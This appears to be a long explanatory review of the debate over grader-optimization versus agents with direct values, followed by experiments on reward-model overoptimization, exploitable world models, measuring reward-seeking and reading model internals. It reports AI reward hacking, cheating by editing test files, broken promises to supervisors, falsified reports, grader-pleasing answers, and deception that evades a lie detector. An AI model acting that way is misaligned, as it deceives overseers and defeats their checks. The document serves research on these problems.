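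At first they act alike. Evaluation-child chooses his plan by consulting a mental model of his mother, which predicts the results, rates them for hard work and good behaviour, and adds the two ratings. The model also rates plans slightly higher if they keep him near the gym teacher, because his mother has a crush on the teacher. So he starts to work a little less and spend more time at the gym. When he becomes much cleverer, he discovers that writing a strange row of symbols on a blackboard and tilting his head at 63 degrees makes the model return ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. He carries out this plan because he cares only about the rating.

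Value-child has no reason to look for the symbols. In Turner's account of value-child's first day, his friends are talking about a video game. He predicts that the conversation will distract him in maths, so he walks off with a classmate to discuss a homework problem. He may compare several plans and pick the one that seems best, but he isn't trying to find the plan with the highest possible rating.

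Value-child can still make terrible mistakes. One reader suggested that he might read about neurosurgery, conclude that an operation would make him more hard-working, ask a friend to perform it, and die. Turner agreed that he could. He also accepts that one motive can distort an agent's judgment about what serves another, as when someone who wants a gold laptop tells himself that buying it will help people by stimulating the economy. Turner claims only that value-child doesn't seek out such errors and tries to avoid the ones he can foresee.

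### Values that steer the search

In a follow-up essay, Turner argues that value-child can judge plans by how much hard work they involve without looking for whatever gets the highest judgement, because a value is not a quantity for the agent to maximise. Turner describes values as learned influences, also called shards, that each affect decisions in certain situations. A liking for sweets, for example, might consist of thousands of small rules formed by past rewards, such as reaching for a sweet that is in view or planning to get some when hungry. These rules help determine what the agent does and thinks about, but no part of the agent searches for the experience that would activate them most strongly.

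Such a value can survive a lot of damage. Someone who lost the rule that makes them salivate at the word "candy" would still like candy. A grader used for brute-force search is more fragile, because a single plan that it mistakenly gives an enormous score will win.

If an agent can reflect on its own thinking, its values also give it some protection, because they influence what it chooses to think about as well as what it does. For example, an agent that values diamonds might consider simulating a hostile superintelligence, foresee that the simulation would talk it into a bad plan, and work on its manufacturing methods instead.

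Reflection helps only to the extent that the agent understands its own errors. The earlier example, with one exploit per million plans, gives a rough idea of how much it could help. Searching ten million plans instead of 100,000 raised the winning score but made the chosen plan worse on average. A grader-optimizer would prefer the larger search, while an agent that cared about the true value and knew how common the exploits were would choose the smaller one. But if that agent thought only one plan in a billion was an exploit, it would expect only about a 1% chance of meeting one among ten million plans and would probably keep searching.

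Vivek Hebbar, another participant in the discussion, suggested how an agent could distrust its own evaluator. Suppose the evaluator is an imperfect attempt to estimate some ideal standard, and the agent uses it to rate the plan "search everything and do whatever this evaluator rates highest". The evaluator may predict that this search would find plans it overrates, and so give the proposal a low rating. Turner liked the suggestion but doesn't think people have an ideal standard behind their ordinary values. Another reader said he didn't know what his own ideal standard was, so it was unclear what he would be trying to approximate.

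### The non-adversarial principle

Turner also thinks that grader-optimization is bad engineering. He appeals to a principle from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI. As Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* explains it, developers should never run a computation that is searching for ways to hurt them. For example, an AI told to put a strawberry on a plate searches for strategies that achieve this. If it starts looking for a way to outwit its developers, the design has already failed, even if they manage to stop it. Arbital compares building such an AI and then restraining it to building a toaster with a heating element and then adding a tiny refrigerator to cool the toast.

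In a system built around a grader, the planner searches for plans that fool the grader, and the grader has to detect them. Developers pay for the computation on both sides, and they get what they wanted only if the grader isn't fooled. Turner compares this to creating a superintelligent sociopath who cares only about making toasters, then arranging the world so that the only way to make toasters is to make diamonds.

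Turner objects to what the trained agent wants, not to the use of graders in training. As his comparison with a chisel implies, rewards can shape an agent that doesn't care about them. He suggests taking a pretrained model and rewarding it for collecting diamonds. *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* argues that it is easy to imagine such training succeeding without a grader that is right about every possible plan. The rewards only have to be accurate in the situations that occur in training, which are far fewer than the plans a superintelligence could invent.

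But training can exploit a grader too. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR AI, discusses AI systems that rely on a "helper" model, as a planner relies on a grader. It argues that a system is more likely to exploit its helper if the helper provides the training signal or if the system understands its own situation, and less likely if the system pursues a goal largely independent of the helper's output. An agent that valued diamonds would have such a goal after training, but during training the reward would favour anything the grader mistook for diamond-making.

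### Getting the values slightly wrong

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, made this problem his main objection. Any powerful AI will carry out plans that some process has strongly selected, so developers need a reason to expect that the process selects for good outcomes and not for something slightly different. An AI that optimises a grader might choose plans that the grader wrongly rates highly, and an AI with values of its own might have different values from the ones its developers intended. Shah thought Turner had described the first danger while assuming that developers had somehow avoided the second.

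The mother might try to produce value-child and instead get "almost-value-child", who values challenges that require hard work. He would enrol in ever harder courses and get worse grades. Similarly, developers who mistake pictures of diamonds for real ones might reward an AI for producing them, and the AI might learn to value the pictures. Or developers might reward the AI for thinking "this will make pretty, transparent rocks", which led to diamonds in training but later leads it to fill the universe with clear quartz.

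A small error of this kind can have a large effect. Suppose an agent values a kilogram of diamond at 1 and a kilogram of quartz at 0.01, and its factory can make either one kilogram of diamond or 1,000 kilograms of quartz each day. To the agent, a day's output of diamond is worth 1 and a day's output of quartz is worth 10. If it chooses by comparing these totals, it will make only quartz.

Turner replied that an agent's values don't have to be perfect. He gave the example of two diamond fanatics, one preferring pink and the other white, and said superintelligent versions of both would make diamonds. He also thought an AI with Shah's present values would do about as well as one with the values Shah would reach after ideal reflection. Shah agreed with that comparison but said it assumed developers could give an AI his present values. He was worried that training would create a different value,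 which the agent would then pursue with all its intelligence. The possibility that an agent might lose one small part of a good value did not worry him.

This objection holds even if Turner is right about how values work. Losing the rule about salivating does little harm, but gaining a rule that favours quartz could be disastrous. Describing both rules as influences on decisions doesn't help developers prevent the second change. On Turner's account, though, an agent might tolerate more errors than a grader could, because nothing would be searching for the agent's worst errors.

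The defender of Turner's view argued that direct values were still more promising because fewer things had to go right. To build an agent that values diamonds, developers only have to make it care about diamonds. With a grader-optimizer, they have to make the agent care about the grader's output and also find a grader that the agent can't fool. Shah replied that counting problems this way could be misleading if they had a common cause. He argued that instilling the right values and building a sound grader are both difficult because people can't accurately evaluate the plans a model produces. If they could, developers could give accurate rewards in training and build a grader that was hard to fool.

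Shah acknowledged that this argument was loose. An 80% solution to the common problem might be enough to instil good values, while a grader-optimizer might need one better than 99%. If so, Turner's approach would have an advantage, but neither side had a way to estimate these figures.

### Where do the plans come from?

Shah did not think that considering only a few plans would make an agent safe, because if the plan generator had learned to produce exploits, those few plans could all be exploits.

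Shah and Turner discussed this using a short program Turner had written to illustrate an agent that values diamonds. The program starts with an empty plan and generates five changes to it. It adopts a change that increases the number of diamonds it predicts, and repeats until it finds no further improvement. Shah thought this looked like an ordinary planner optimising the output of a diamond-evaluator, and asked why it didn't count as a grader-optimizer.

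Turner answered that the two kinds of agent would think of different plans, just as a businessman and an animal-welfare activist do after years of caring about different things. An agent rewarded in training for getting high numbers from a diamond-grader would have learned a lot about that grader, and might suggest studying its code. One rewarded for finding diamonds would have learned about diamonds. It might come up with a plan that fooled its evaluator by accident, but Turner would be surprised if it suggested attacking the evaluator.

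Turner also argued that an agent can keep making local improvements without trying to reach the highest possible score. He compared such an agent to gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts a network in small steps that reduce its loss. Someone could argue from the code alone that gradient descent looks for the lowest possible loss, and Shah thought this would be a decent first approximation. Turner disagreed, because a small network can sometimes reach a lower loss by learning from a larger network than by training directly, so direct training must have missed a better solution.

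Shah didn't see how these details changed the conclusion, even if he accepted them all. If the agents differ because training rewarded different things, their safety depends on what training rewarded. Turner would have to explain why developers would reward real diamonds more reliably than they could build a sound grader, which his argument about motivation didn't do.

The defender of Turner's view gave the best argument that a good generator could make an imperfect evaluator safe enough. Suppose a program scores images by how much they look like faces. An unrestricted search would find meaningless patterns that score higher than any face. Now suppose instead that a model trained to produce natural-looking faces makes 10,000 images, and the program picks the five highest-scoring ones. The defender bet that all five would still be faces, because the generator would hardly ever produce such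 patterns.

A sceptic replied that intelligent agents come up with new plans. An AI that wants to make a million dollars and can think of opening a print shop can probably also think of printing counterfeit money. If its values don't distinguish real bills from counterfeit ones, it will be equally satisfied with counterfeits. The defender doubted that an agent would understand the difference well enough to plan a forgery while its values still ignored that difference. The defender also argued that the agent would have learned to suggest the kinds of plans that had earned real money in training.

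The face example supports the defender as long as the new plans resemble the ones that training rewarded. But the SmartVault's owner wants defences that no human would have thought of, and a generator that stays close to familiar plans may not provide them. If it proposes less familiar plans, its past success becomes weaker evidence that the evaluator will judge them correctly.

### A grader that is good enough for its planner

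Shah also argued that a grader only needs to be good enough that the agent can't find and exploit its errors, even if it is wrong about some possible plans. Turner was considering a search over every possible plan, while Shah was considering a particular grader and planner. A planner with limited intelligence may never find the grader's worst errors.

A grader that sees only finished plans would be easy to fool. If a plan tells people to make a certain DNA sequence and release it in a pond, the grader may not know what the sequence is for, whereas an agent that wrote the plan for its own purposes would. Shah accepted that this was an advantage for an agent with direct values, but he thought a well-designed grader would also see the reasoning behind the plan, and perhaps the whole history of the planner's training. Getting this information to the grader is the informed oversight problem again.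 Developers who want to instil values must solve it too, because otherwise they can't be sure what they are rewarding.

The agent may also become more intelligent after deployment. A grader would then have to judge plans that nobody had anticipated, while an agent that valued the goal directly might no longer need a grader. Shah thought that such an agent would still face dangers, just as, if people could edit their own brains, several would probably destroy themselves through carelessness. The agent could avoid this by thinking carefully about how each change would affect its values, but a good grader could check plans just as carefully. It could reject any plan that made the planner much more intelligent without improving the grader, and approve plans for making the grader wiser.

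The defender pointed out that this isn't enough if tricking the grader scores even higher. For example, if a plan to improve the grader scores 9 and a plan to trick it scores 10, a grader-optimizer will choose to trick it. Shah agreed but didn't think the point helped to decide between the two approaches, because he was assuming a grader that the agent couldn't trick, just as the defender was assuming an agent with the right values.

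Shah's own proposal was to use a robust grader to oversee the model in training and accept whatever motivations developed. He did not aim to build a grader-optimizer, but he thought one would be acceptable if training happened to produce it.

### Searching a concept for its errors

Even an agent that cares about diamonds has to decide what counts as one. Shah imagined an AI with a huge fleet of diamond factories that discovers a way to save energy by allowing some impurities. At that scale, an efficiency gain of 0.001% is enormous, so the AI thinks hard about whether slightly impure stones are still diamonds. One could describe the AI as searching for errors in its own concept of a diamond while also having to defend the concept against that search. Shah asked how this differed from a planner searching for errors in its grader.

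The defender replied that the agent would try to protect the concept because it wanted to keep making diamonds. It might decide that a purity of 99.9% was acceptable but realise that a series of small concessions could leave it making something else. Before changing the process, it could therefore commit to going no lower. The defender guessed, without much confidence, that the agent would end up accepting roughly the level of impurity it had considered normal when it first learned the concept.

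The defender had also claimed that a grader-optimizer works at cross purposes with itself, so that even an agent with bad aims should give up grader-optimization after thinking about it. Shah's counterexample was AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that chooses its actions to maximise an external reward. An agent like AIXI can't reflect on its grader's mistakes, so it is not at cross purposes with itself, and ignoring the reward would not help it achieve anything it wants. The defender conceded, "I claimed too much there."

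The conflict is then between the agent and the people who built it. Shah argued that the same could be true of an agent with direct values. Developers would try to make its values match theirs, while the agent searched for outcomes that scored highly by its values but not by theirs. The defender answered that such an agent would not particularly want to widen the gap between its values and the developers', and would try to keep its values from drifting. Shah replied by restating the defender's paragraph with the grader's evaluations in place of the agent's values. He argued that a grader-optimizer does not particularly want to make its grader less accurate either.

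The two agents do differ when the error is about facts. Suppose a plan is meant to make 1,000 diamonds, but the agent discovers that the machine will break before making any. An agent that values diamonds will drop the plan, but a grader-optimizer will keep it if the grader still predicts 1,000 diamonds, and may look for other plans whose flaws the grader doesn't detect. In the SmartVault, an agent that wanted the diamond to be safe would use anything it knew about acid to correct an overconfident forecast about the steel door.

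Valuing a goal directly does not provide the same protection when the agent's values are wrong. An agent that values quartz can have perfectly accurate beliefs about its factories, and those beliefs will help it make more quartz. An agent that cared only about keeping the diamond on its pedestal would not object to sealing the owner inside the vault.

### The programmer's point of view

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, thought Turner had only hidden the conflict. Suppose a programmer wants an agent to make diamonds. An agent trained to value diamonds directly will pursue what it understands diamonds to be, while a grader-optimizer will pursue what its grader counts as diamonds. If either differs from what the programmer meant, the programmer may see that agent as exploiting a loophole. The agent that values diamonds directly will have no internal conflict, because it will think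 it has found a brilliant way to make more diamonds, but the programmer will be no better off.

Byrnes also suspected that Turner was really objecting to simple graders that never change, have to judge an enormous range of plans, and can't take into account that a plan seems suspicious. If a grader judged plans by comparing them with a billion examples, developers could probably delete a few without much effect. In that case, agents with graders could tolerate small errors too.

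Byrnes also thought that Turner's argument treated two different ideas as one. The first is that people do what they feel motivated to do, which Byrnes considered almost true by definition. The second is hedonism, which is more unusual. A hedonist works out how to produce the best possible feelings and then does whatever achieves that. Someone can choose a holiday because the idea feels good without going on the holiday in order to feel good.

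Turner replied that he found nothing to disagree with in this comment. In December 2022, after talking with Byrnes, he clarified that by grader-optimization he meant an agent optimizing mainly or only for the grader's output. A man who thinks of five things to do with his brother and chooses the one that sounds most fun is not a grader-optimizer, but he would be if his only goal in life were to find the plan he would rate as most fun. This clarification settled much of the misunderstanding about graders, but it left open how a programmer could give an agent the same understanding of diamonds.

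### What they agreed on

Turner tried to find the remaining disagreement by guessing how he and Shah would each rate the difficulty of the two approaches:

| Task | Approach | Turner | Shah, as Turner guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the agent the intended motivation | Grader-optimization | Very, very hard | Hard |
| Giving the agent the intended motivation | Direct values | Moderate to hard | Hard |
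| Getting good results once it has that motivation | Grader-optimization | Extremely hard | Very hard |
| Getting good results once it has that motivation | Direct values | Hard | Hard |

Shah replied that he still didn't have a clear enough definition of a grader-optimizer to know which part of the argument he rejected. He couldn't find a definition that excluded Turner's program but included an agent that chooses whatever action its overseer would approve of most. Turner admitted he was unsure exactly which agents counted as grader-optimizers, which was why he had relied on examples.

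Turner and Shah agreed more in practice. Turner expected two well-known training proposals, iterated amplification (in which people oversee an AI with help from other AIs) and debate (in which AIs argue before a judge), to produce agents with direct goals. His criticism therefore didn't apply to those agents. Shah would want to use the same methods, along with tools for examining a network's reasoning, to notice when an agent was developing the wrong values. But Turner thought researchers would waste a lot of time looking for graders that nobody could exploit, and that a different view of motivation should lead to different research.

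Shah and the defender eventually agreed that it isn't obvious which approach is better, but the defender still favoured an agent that valued the goal directly. The defender thought that even if developers could read a grader-optimizer's thoughts and stop it whenever it planned a trick, it would never want those restraints to work. Developers with tools that good should use them to give the agent the right values instead, the defender thought.

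Shah leaned slightly the other way because people often don't know which values to instil. If developers can't decide whether diamonds or sapphires are better, they will struggle to reward the right one in training, but a grader can give its highest score to a plan that helps them decide. The defender replied that training doesn't require a precise definition and pointed out that people have taught a simulated agent to do a backflip just by judging its attempts, but those people already knew they wanted a backflip.

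Turner later reread his essay and still considered it "a nice medium-sized insight". He thought it might eventually apply to language models trained to act as agents. Neither he nor his critics could tell from argument alone whether such training would make a model value its task or its grade, but researchers have since begun testing models for reward-seeking.

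## What happens when real systems are optimised against learned graders and readouts?

Experimenters can measure how far a learned grader misleads a search only if they know the true value of what the search picks. Human judgements are expensive to collect, and people can be fooled too, so most experiments use tasks where the true value comes from another source, such as a larger grader, an answer key or a simulator.

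### A large grader in place of human judges

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the ground truth. The gold model labelled the better answer in each pair of answers written by a language model. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

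They tried best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the system keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, which is a small brute-force search over plans. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself so that it writes high-scoring answers more often.

They compared each optimised system with the original model by KL divergence, which they call KL distance. Take an answer from the optimised system, ask how many times more likely it has become than it was originally, and take the logarithm. The KL distance is the average of that logarithm over the optimised system's answers. For best-of-n sampling it depends only on n:

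```
KL = log n − (n − 1)/n
```

The KL distance is 0 for a single answer, about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 and about 10 for the best of 60,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL distance, and R for the gain in gold score over the original model, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves:

```
best-of-n sampling:       R(d) = d × ( α − β × d )
reinforcement learning:   R(d) = d × ( α − β × log d )
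```

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. A large α means the gold score rises quickly at first, and a large β means the gain soon disappears. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers, with a gain of 1.25. By d = 5, or about 200 billion answers, the gain has gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, then found that it also predicted the results of a search over 60,000. The proxy's score kept rising throughout the decline in gold score.

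The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and the larger ones did better. As size increased, β fell smoothly, so developers could optimise further and gain more before the decline began. More training comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance.

A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started with better answers. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same for both models. This mildly supports Shah's view that a grader only has to be good enough for its planner, since the more capable model did not exploit the proxy more. However, Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes, and neither model could deliberately manipulate a grader. They warn that their curves may not hold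 for models that can.

The fall in gold score rules out the mild case, in which the grader's errors are normally distributed and unrelated to true quality. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike the proxy's training examples. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better because this was true in its training examples, and keep rewarding length well after it has stopped improving the answers.

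Their design may also understate the problem, because the gold model is itself a learned grader. If the proxy and the gold model overrate the same kind of bad answer, the experiment counts that answer as a success.

The same effect occurs without a separate grader. Direct alignment algorithms train a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for the truth. That curve's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic. The training pairs are still an imperfect record of what people want, and a model can be optimised too far towards them.

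Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much gain a given amount of preference data can support. They first proved a limit for a simplified case in which the true quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution:

```
gain  ≤  σ × √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )
```

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality, K is the KL distance allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the fraction of possible answers relevant to a particular question. M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, and the data contain no information about the rest. Even someone who used the data perfectly could do no better than pick the best of the compared answers, and the best of many normal draws improves very slowly with the number of draws. If 1,000 relevant comparisons set the limit on the gain, doubling that limit would take about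 8 trillion relevant comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues then tested the pattern with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. Their formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. It implies that developers should let the KL distance grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data, because further optimisation risks exploiting the proxy. But the formula describes average gains, so developers can't use it to estimate how much harm the worst exploit could do.

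### Checking against an answer key

Questions with known answers avoid the need for a gold model. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a 3-billion-parameter Llama model write up to 512 answers to each question, and an open reward model called OASST picked one. They then checked whether the chosen answer was correct:

| Question set | Best accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
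|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BBH-Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

On the reasoning tasks, the longer search lost nine-tenths of the accuracy that a shorter one had achieved. A search of 512 answers would rarely find a one-in-a-million exploit, so answers that this grader overrated must have been fairly common. Yu and colleagues used a small language model and a modest grader, so their figures don't predict how a stronger pair would perform. But they do show a fall in real accuracy, not just a disagreement between graders.

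The weakness is well known. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) cites several earlier reports of it and describes best-of-n as one of the most widely used ways to improve answers without further training.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) present a theorem about when more search becomes harmful. According to the theorem, as n increases in best-of-n sampling, true quality either rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction exactly once. If the theorem were right, a developer who had seen quality fall and then start to rise could safely keep searching.

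As stated, though, the theorem is too strong. Rank all possible answers by proxy score, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Suppose that an answer is good if its rank is between 0.5 and 0.9, or between 0.999 and 0.99999, and bad otherwise. The chance that best-of-n sampling picks a good answer is then:

| Answers searched | Chance of a good answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40% |
| 3 | 61% |
| 100 | 9% |
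| 10,000 | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | almost 0% |

Quality rises, falls, rises and then falls again. The conclusion does hold if average quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases. That may be a reasonable assumption for many graders, but developers would have to check it at the highest scores, where they have the least data.

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the proxy wrong only about the answers it scored highest. Even when it was wrong about just the top 5%, ordinary best-of-n sampling did noticeably worse than a gentler selection rule once n reached about 50, and the gentler rule earned about 10% more true reward. Although such a proxy is right about 95% of answers, the answer it scores highest out of 50 has a 92% chance of being one it is wrong about.

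They also trained small proxies on another model's preferences, sometimes with noise deliberately added to a quarter of the labels, and used them to choose among 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs the true score rose and then fell. Where a proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, it was best not to optimise against it at all.

### Planning with a mistaken predictor

The SmartVault has a predictor as well as a grader, and a search can exploit either. Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, studied planners that use learned world models, which predict what a simulated robot or other agent will see after a sequence of actions. The planner searches for a plan whose predicted result matches a picture of the goal, and scores each plan by the distance between the two. This score doesn't use a learned model of human approval, and most of the possible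 errors are in the prediction.

The main planner that Tian and colleagues tested uses the cross-entropy method. In each round it samples 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and samples the next round's sequences from around those. It normally carries out a plan only after the last round. Tian and colleagues carried out its current plan in the simulator after every round to see whether further search was helping.

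In a task called Wall, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. The planner's success rate peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. By round 30, the planner was failing 52% of the problems that one of its earlier plans had solved. Wherever Tian and colleagues could compare a failing final plan with an earlier successful one, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost.

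Tian and colleagues traced much of this to a mistake in the training data. In the video frames, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the recorded positions showed only one. The predictor therefore underestimated the effect of actions on position by half, and the search favoured plans with actions that were too large. When they corrected the positions and trained the predictor further, the success rate rose to 82%, and the planner failed on only 5% of the problems it had solved earlier. Before the correction, the predictor's ordinary test results had looked normal despite the mistake.

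A direct translator would not have helped with these plans, because the predictor's internal state represented the agent at its goal, and the translator would have truthfully reported that. Scores computed from the prediction barely distinguished good plans from bad ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall. The best of several measures of how unusual the prediction looked scored 0.56 there, and 0.63 on a task in which a robot arm moves a cube.

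However, the predicted states could help identify bad plans. When a plan was bad, the actions that a small network estimated from those states often differed from the planned ones. Penalising this difference raised success on Wall to 76%. A reporter that could answer questions about the steps of a prediction, and not only its result, might therefore have detected a problem.

Of 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved at some point. The other six lost at most 8%, and two of those lost none. Letting the agent act, look around and plan again helped. On Wall, where the standard procedure stops each search after ten rounds, a second plan brought the success rate to 88%. Replanning only helps if the damage from the first bad plan can be undone, and the SmartVault's owner might not get the diamond back.

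*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect such errors. It calls a world model exploitable if the model ranks one policy above another that does better in the real environment, and proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of policies is large. One reversed pair is enough to meet this definition, so the result doesn't imply that the policy the planner chooses will be bad. Under a looser definition, the paper derives a planning horizon within which exploitation can be avoided.

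### Do current models pursue the grade itself?

None of these systems needed to have a high score as a goal. Best-of-n sampling is a few lines of code, and it will pick an overrated answer whether or not the language model knows that a grader exists. Turner was worried that training might produce a grader-optimizer, a system that does have that goal.

Current models show signs of this. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during a test seemed to be driven mainly by learning how the test's scorer worked. Models also sometimes write about graders in their reasoning. In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even ones.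 The model decided to satisfy the grader and answered 4.

Such examples are hard to turn into a measurement. A model may act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it, and a model that reads about a grader in its instructions may suspect a test. The full study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), therefore changed what models believed before testing them. Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts, describing a world in which a grader rewards one thing and another authority prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described what each authority liked but never how an AI behaved, so that the model couldn't simply imitate an example.

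The opposition between authorities matters. Suppose a model learns only that the grader likes programs to use double quotation marks, and then starts using them. It might be seeking reward, or it might have inferred that users like them too. If the documents also make clear that users prefer single quotation marks, serving the users and pleasing the grader require different choices. For a feature f, such as double quotation marks, Højmark and colleagues measured:

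```
gap = logit( rate of f when the grader likes f and the other authority dislikes it )
    − logit( rate of f when the grader dislikes f and the other authority likes it )

where logit(r) = log( r / (1 − r) )
```

A positive gap means the model tends to follow the grader. The logit keeps the measure useful when a model uses a feature almost always or almost never.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a known authority and tested whether the gap identified it. On short programming tasks, the gap identified the authority every time. In one comparison, the rate at which a model trained to please graders chose a programming style changed by 81 percentage points when the researchers swapped the grader's and users' preferences. On three other sets of tasks, a model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training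 and to the original model's preference for the grader, so the method seems better at detecting changes than at ranking authorities exactly.

They then examined four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run for OpenAI's o3 model. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints. Gaps between other authorities changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints had simply learned more from the documents. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

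A further test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using the tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who wanted honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. The table gives the proportion of promises each checkpoint broke:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
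|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one. Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate, so learning that the grader wanted honesty changed its behaviour most, even though the same documents described leaders who wanted the task finished. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

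Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained to pass programming tests. Both had learned to cheat by editing the test files. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 without this training. Kimi K2.5's shift rose only from 2 points to 15, which matched Redwood's impression that it had absorbed the training less fully. The documents never mentioned the tricks these models had learned, so the training seems to have given them a broader tendency to please graders.

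Turner's alternative depends on rewards being able to produce an agent that values the task instead of the grade. In these results, more reinforcement learning moved the model in the wrong direction. But the trend comes from one training run, on mostly short programming tasks. Nobody was trying to give that model particular values, and developers who did try might get better results.

The study also doesn't establish that any model is a grader-optimizer in the strict sense. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it seeks approval as its final aim or because approval protects some other aim, for instance by making developers less likely to retrain it. Their documents told the models what the grader rewarded, so the study doesn't show whether a model would search for errors that nobody had described, as the SmartVault's planner does.

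### Reading what a model represents

ELK's success depends on whether anyone can read a predictor's internal state correctly. Early tests used small, artificial cases where researchers already knew the truth.

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, built four text datasets, one of them based on the diamond in the vault. Each example came with several measurements of whether some outcome had occurred. When all the measurements were positive, a detector had to tell whether the outcome was real or something had tampered with them, using a model that could predict the measurements. The only examples with trustworthy labels were easy ones without tampering, much like the training data available to the vault's owner. The best techniques beat simple alternatives on most of the datasets but still made mistakes. Even a perfect result would not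 have shown that a detector would hold up against a planner, because the examples were fixed in advance and no planner was choosing the ones most likely to fool it.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to give systematically wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained probes, simple formulas that estimate an answer from a network's activations, on prompts that the model answered truthfully. These probes could often find the right answer in "Bob" prompts too. The best method recovered 89% of the accuracy lost between truthful and untruthful prompts, on the scale where 0.5 is guesswork, and 75% when the questions were harder than those in the probe's training.

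This is encouraging, because the probe generalised from easy, truthful cases to hard, untruthful ones, as a reporter would have to. But the truthful prompts contained another name, "Alice", and the models had learned to answer correctly when it appeared. A probe might have read the model's prediction of what Alice would say. Such a probe would give the right answers in this experiment, but it would be a kind of human simulator and would fail on any question that Alice got wrong.

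More recent readers are closer to the reporter that Christiano and colleagues described. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary English. These readers could sometimes recover facts or tendencies that had been trained into a model but did not appear in the text it was processing. This doesn't show that the readers translate correctly in general, because the researchers could check only answers they already knew.

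Developers have also begun to apply such tools to their most capable models. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic monitored the internal activations of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In another model, Claude Fable 5, probes distinguished environments that were easy to exploit from harder ones, and the distinction grew over training. When Anthropic altered the activations to suppress the model's representation of a grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because it indicates that the model was using the information. It still doesn't show exactly what the model represented, or whether a reader would describe it correctly.

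All these readers examined models that were not being optimised against them. The SmartVault planner, by contrast, searches for plans that earn a good report. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, came closer to this by using a lie detector that reads activations to help decide which answers to reward. They tested whether training would then make a language model more honest or better at telling lies that the detector missed.

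Reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers of its own, produced some models that gave deceptive answers more than 85% of the time. It produced honest models if the detector caught a large enough share of lies, or if a strong enough KL penalty kept the model close to its starting point. Training on a fixed set of answers consistently kept deception below 25% at realistic levels of detector accuracy.

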